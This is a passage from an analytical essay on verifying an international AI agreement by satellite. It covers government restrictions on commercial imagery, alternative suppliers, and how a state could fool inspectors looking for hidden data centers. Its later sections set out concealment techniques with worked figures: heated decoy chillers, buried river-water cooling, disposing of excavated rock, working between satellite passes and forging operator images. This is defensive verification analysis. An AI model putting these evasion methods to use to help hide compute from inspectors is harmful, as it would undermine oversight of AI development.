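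CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company, and Iran had other sources, including a Chinese-built satellite it acquired in 2024. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told the magazine that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure an indefinite one did. He suspected the real motive was embarrassment over what images had revealed. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which works on space security, thought the hold would affect the American public's understanding more than the battlefield.

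Lair's argument is persuasive for vehicles and ships, which move within two weeks. It is less persuasive for fixed targets, since an attacker can use later images to see whether a strike worked. Data centers are fixed targets that an enemy might want to bomb, so a government could give a plausible security reason for withholding the images that inspectors need.

Journalists objected mostly to the loss of time. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, said in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that a two-week delay forced his team to qualify its findings until it could see the site. Benjamin Strick, another investigator, told CJR that the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike matter most. The New York Times report also warned of harm to the monitoring of Iran's nuclear program and to humanitarian work, such as assessing refugees'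 needs and the safety of their camps.

Washington Post reporters found a partial substitute, using a check similar to the inspectors' task. Iran had published satellite images of more than a hundred strikes on bases used by the United States and its partners. Because Iran was a party to the war, the reporters compared its images with the last high-resolution images available from Planet and with newer, lower-resolution images from the European Copernicus program. The comparison suggested that the Iranian images were authentic. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 US military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

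The reporters also searched older Planet images and found ten damaged structures that Iran's images did not include. An interested party can supply genuine pictures and still leave some out. Evan Hill, one of them, said that newer Planet images would have made the work more precise and removed any remaining doubt about authenticity.

### How the US government can limit images

Since 1992, American companies have needed a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to operate commercial imaging satellites. The license lets the government order a company to withhold images for national security, a power called shutter control. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used this power.

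In 2020, revised rules narrowed the government's power to restrict satellite images. Any restriction must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary. The government can generally order a temporary limit on collection or distribution only if foreign companies do not already offer much the same images. That may be why it asked Planet to act voluntarily in 2026, though this is a guess.

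Congress has also limited resolution by statute. The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment of 1997 kept American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than 2 meters per pixel, and the government applied it to the Palestinian territories too. At that resolution, the hypothetical hall would still be 150 pixels long, but a rooftop cooling unit of 12 by 2.5 meters would cover only about 6 pixels by 1. Financiarul's *Israel-Gaza* reports that the government relaxed the limit to 40 centimeters in July 2020, after Airbus and other foreign companies had begun selling sharper images. *Endangered Archaeology in Gaza*, from the heritage-recording project EAMENA, reports that researchers still had limited open access to sharp images of the area after the change.

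The government can also restrict access to images as a customer. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, which required no order to the company. In 2025, after President Trump paused aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had paid for. An inspectorate should therefore sign its own contracts with operators rather than depend on images that a member state buys for it.

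### The conflict of interest in an AI agreement

The United States has more large data centers than any other country, so it would be among the states that inspectors most need to check. It licenses several leading image suppliers and buys from them. Planet Labs has reported a $13.2 million renewal with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, and a $12.8 million award from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. NEWSru.co.il describes the U.S. government as the companies' main customer. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry, which could increase the government's influence over these suppliers.

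If the employee's hall were in Texas, the US government could ask American satellite operators not to photograph it, instead of forging images. The Planet case shows that a company may agree without a formal order. China would have similar influence over its own operators if the hall were in Inner Mongolia.

A government's influence over its satellite companies favors concealing its own sites, which helps inspectors weigh the images they receive. An American company's image of an undeclared hall in Texas would be especially convincing, because the US government had a reason to suppress it. If the image showed an empty field instead, inspectors would need confirmation from a foreign operator. A missing image means little if the company has withheld images of a whole region, as Planet did, but a gap over a single industrial estate, with the rest of the country visible, would be a reason to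 investigate further.

All the known restrictions concerned wars, military sites or, under Kyl-Bingaman, the security of an ally. The US government is not publicly known to have asked a company to hide an ordinary commercial building in peacetime. An agreement could reduce the risk by forbidding the parties from using licenses, requests or exclusive purchases to block images of places it covers. An exception for military bases would be hard to avoid. CBS News says Vantor has restricted images of American bases for years, and a state could put a data center inside a base.

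### Suppliers outside the United States

When Planet's images became unavailable, investigators turned to European, South American and Asian satellites. Some bought images from resellers such as Soar in Australia, SI Imaging Services in South Korea and Up42 in Germany, and others from Airbus in France, which charges a few hundred dollars per image. ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* reports that European companies rushed to replace at least some of what American providers had supplied.

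The employee's hall would probably be easier to photograph than Iran was, since few governments would have a security reason to protect it. But foreign operators can also face restrictions from their own governments. Airbus would not tell CJR how it handled images of the region, saying only that it follows sanctions, export controls and other rules. Since 2007, a German law has let the government stop the sale of sensitive satellite images.

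Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that Chinese companies could supply many of the same scenes. That would help most with sites in the United States, because Washington has little hold over those companies. But in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms, including MizarVision, for providing satellite images to Iran, and an inspectorate that relied on a sanctioned supplier might have trouble paying it.

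Access to images from public programs is harder to cut off, but it can still be restricted. On 13 July, the European Union decided to delay the release of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of a small part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours (Council Decision 2026/1716, described in Malagis 2026). The decision followed an American diplomatic request in May, according to LB.ua's *ЄС затримує оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу* (2026). The EU declared the decision void two weeks after making it.

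Other delays were not announced. In October, Bellingcat reported that images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. Digi24's *CE limitează accesul la imaginile din satelit* reports that the European Commission then confirmed "restrictive measures" without saying where they applied. A spokesperson said the EU does not publish such measures unless the Council decides otherwise. Hunterbrook's *EU Restricts Public Access to Satellite Imagery Over Red Sea* found an earlier case in the Red Sea, where Sentinel-2 images were 24 to 48 hours late.

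The secrecy is a larger concern than the delay, because inspectors might not know that a rule applied to their site. They can detect such a rule by recording how soon after each pass the image normally appears. Landsat, the other main free source, belongs to the US government, which has withdrawn funding for the next satellite in the series and is considering handing the work to private companies.

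### Satellites and capacity that states buy

Governments have begun to buy guaranteed access. In September, Germany's interior ministry signed a contract for dedicated use of Planet satellites that take very sharp images, with the data stored on European computers. Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) calls Germany the first civil government to buy this service. The country's mapping agency will distribute the images to other civil authorities. Planet Labs' *Planet Opens State-of-the-Art Satellite Manufacturing in Berlin* (2026) describes a factory that could eventually build 60 satellites a year, each with a resolution of about 30 centimeters.

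Dedicated capacity protects a customer from being outbid, as others were in 2001. It offers less protection against US government restrictions, because anyone under American jurisdiction who runs a private imaging satellite needs a US license, wherever the satellite is built or its data is stored. Owning the satellites would give the customer more protection. Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* reports that Planet is building satellites for Japan, Germany and Sweden and will transfer control of them to those governments after launch.

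A German satellite would be a poor check on a hall in Germany, though a good one on a hall in Texas or Inner Mongolia. An international inspectorate would therefore want satellite capacity from at least two owners in different countries, or a satellite of its own. Common Space, a nonprofit group, wants to launch a satellite for humanitarian workers and journalists without government funding, but it still has to raise the money and find a country outside US control to license the satellite.

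If every supplier of sharp images refused, the inspectors would have only the free ones, which are too coarse to show roof equipment, so no satellite image could replace a visit.

### Decoys

Independent acquisition guarantees only that an image matches what is on the ground. In spring 1944, Allied planners wanted the German army to expect the invasion of France near Calais rather than in Normandy. Double agents under British control reported a large army group in southeast England, most of which did not exist. To match the reports, workers floated dummy landing craft made of canvas and steel tube in English harbors and rivers, and stage builders put up a false oil dock at Dover. German pilots could take genuine photographs of these decoys.

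The German command kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the landings. Roger Hesketh, who worked on the deception and later wrote its official history, gave most of the credit to the agents and very little to the dummies, partly because German aircraft seldom got through to photograph them. The case still shows a weakness in the inspectors' method. The German analysts had human sources and their own photographs, but Allied planners controlled both what the agents reported and what stood on the ground, so agreement between the two confirmed nothing.

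A foreign rival trying to frame a state could not easily build decoys on that state's territory, but the state itself could, and it might do so to make inspectors waste their visits. Suppose an agreement allows three visits a year, and a state with one real data center builds nine empty imitations across the country. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 30 percent chance of visiting the real one in a given year. A state could also discredit an honest employee by moving the computers out of a real data center and leaving an empty shell for inspectors to find.

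Measuring heights by shadow and radar would expose equipment painted on a roof. It would not expose empty steel boxes of the right size. A thermal image would, unless the state heated them, and that would be cheap. A warm surface in a light wind loses roughly 15 watts per square meter for each degree above the air temperature. To keep 40 dummy chillers, each covering 30 square meters, 10 °C warmer than the air would take

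1,200 m² × 10 °C × 15 W per m² per °C = 180,000 watts

or 0.18 megawatts. Real chillers of that size would be removing 60 megawatts of heat. The sensor records the temperature of the boxes and can't tell how much heat is passing through them. Only a ground visit, or reliable records of the power going into the site, could settle the question.

### Covered cooling and underground halls

Hiding a working data center is harder than imitating one, because the heat has to leave. Suppose the owner covers the chillers with a light roof that lets air in and out at the sides. No satellite image would show the fans, so the inspectors could not estimate power from them. The openings, however, have to be very large. If the air warms by 10 °C on its way through, removing 60 megawatts requires

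air flow = heat ÷ (air density × heat capacity × temperature rise) = 60,000,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1,000 × 10) = 5,000 cubic meters per second

At 2.5 meters per second, that much air needs 2,000 square meters of openings to enter the hall and another 2,000 to leave. The hall's two long walls, each 300 by 15 meters, total 9,000 square meters, so vents would take up nearly half of that area. An image taken from directly overhead would not show the vents, but two slanted images from opposite sides would show both walls.

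Water cooling is much easier to hide. River water that warms by the same 10 °C would carry away the 60 megawatts at only 1.4 cubic meters per second, which fits in one buried pipe about a meter wide. The outflow would warm a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second by an average of 0.14 °C, too little for a thermal satellite to detect reliably. Inspectors would have to find the trench and the pumping station in older images, as the IAEA found the pipes and pumps at Dair Alzour.

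An underground hall would also leave its clearest evidence during construction. Racks for 50 megawatts of computers would need about 4,000 square meters, on the floor-space assumptions used earlier for 5,000 chips. Doubling that area for aisles and other equipment, with a ceiling 6 meters high, would mean digging out 48,000 cubic meters of rock. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space, so the builders would have to get rid of about 72,000 cubic meters. A heap 5 meters high would cover about 1.4 hectares, or 144 Sentinel-2 pixels, so repeated free images could show it growing.

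If the builders used an old mine or military tunnel, there would be no new heap of excavated rock, and if they dug a new hall, they could tip the rock into a working quarry. If they also cooled the hall with river water and buried the power cable, none of the satellite methods would reliably find it. Inspectors would then depend on the employee's account, electricity records, chip inventories and access to the site.

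### Activity between satellite passes

Optical satellites pass at predictable times, so people on the ground can plan around them. In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The US ambassador showed Indian officials a picture, and India called off the test. Before the tests of May 1998, the engineers at Pokhran worked mostly at night, returned heavy machines to the same places by morning and kept track of satellite passes. The first explosions surprised American intelligence.

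The ambassador's picture stopped one test, but it also helped the Indians learn what to hide. Inspectors face the same tradeoff when they show an accused state their evidence. They can limit the harm by first collecting all the images they expect to need, then showing only those that support the point in dispute.

Taking images more often helps catch activity that happens at random times, but it helps less when someone schedules the activity to avoid the satellites. Suppose loading servers onto trucks takes 20 hours spread over a week. An image taken at a random moment would have about a 12 percent chance of catching a truck, and ten such images would have about a 72 percent chance of catching at least one. If the crew loads only at night, ten mid-morning optical images would catch none of the trucks. Radar satellites can take images at night, and an operator with many of them is hard to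 schedule around. But an image of a truck at a loading bay doesn't show what the truck is carrying, and satellites can't see loading that happens indoors.

Inspectors have a similar problem when a site has changed since the date in the allegation. Archive images may show that a row of chillers was there in March and gone by June. But if the outside has stayed the same, they cannot show whether AI chips filled the hall in March. A prompt visit might find cabling and cooling pipes suited to AI servers, but an owner with enough time could remove those as well.

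### False data from an operator

The remaining possibility is that the operator's own image is false. Companies have altered what customers see. In 2018, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found that the Russian map service Yandex had blurred more than 300 buildings and bases in Turkey and Israel. The blurring was obvious and revealed the locations of the sites it covered. The old resolution limit also made American images of Israel deliberately coarser, though it added nothing false.

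Intruders have reached satellite systems too. In 2011, a commission of the US Congress reported that someone had interfered with two American earth-observation satellites, Landsat 7 and Terra, in 2007 and 2008. With Terra, the intruders completed every step needed to control the satellite but sent it no commands. In 2014, attackers broke into NOAA's computers, and the agency cut off some satellite data while it responded. Military radars on the ground also interfere with some Sentinel-1 images, leaving bright stripes that analysts have learned to recognize.

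There is no public case of an intruder, an employee or a government adding or removing a building in the data an operator delivered. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody would have heard about a successful case. A forger who controlled an operator's computers could produce an edited capture with correct metadata and a hash that matched the operator's records.

Such a forger would have the most trouble hiding a large building. A hall that has stood for three years may appear in hundreds of Planet's daily images and in many free ones. To erase it, the forger would have to change every image in the archive and every copy that other customers had already downloaded, then do the same at other operators. Inspectors can test for this by buying an old image through another customer and comparing it with the operator's current copy.

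A row of chillers is a much easier target for forgery. It may appear in only one or two sharp images from a single company, and Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show whether those are false. Promptly ordering an image from a second operator would expose the forgery if the real roof had not changed since the first image was taken. If workers had altered the roof in the meantime, the two images would differ, and inspectors could not tell from them whether the equipment had moved or one of the images was false.
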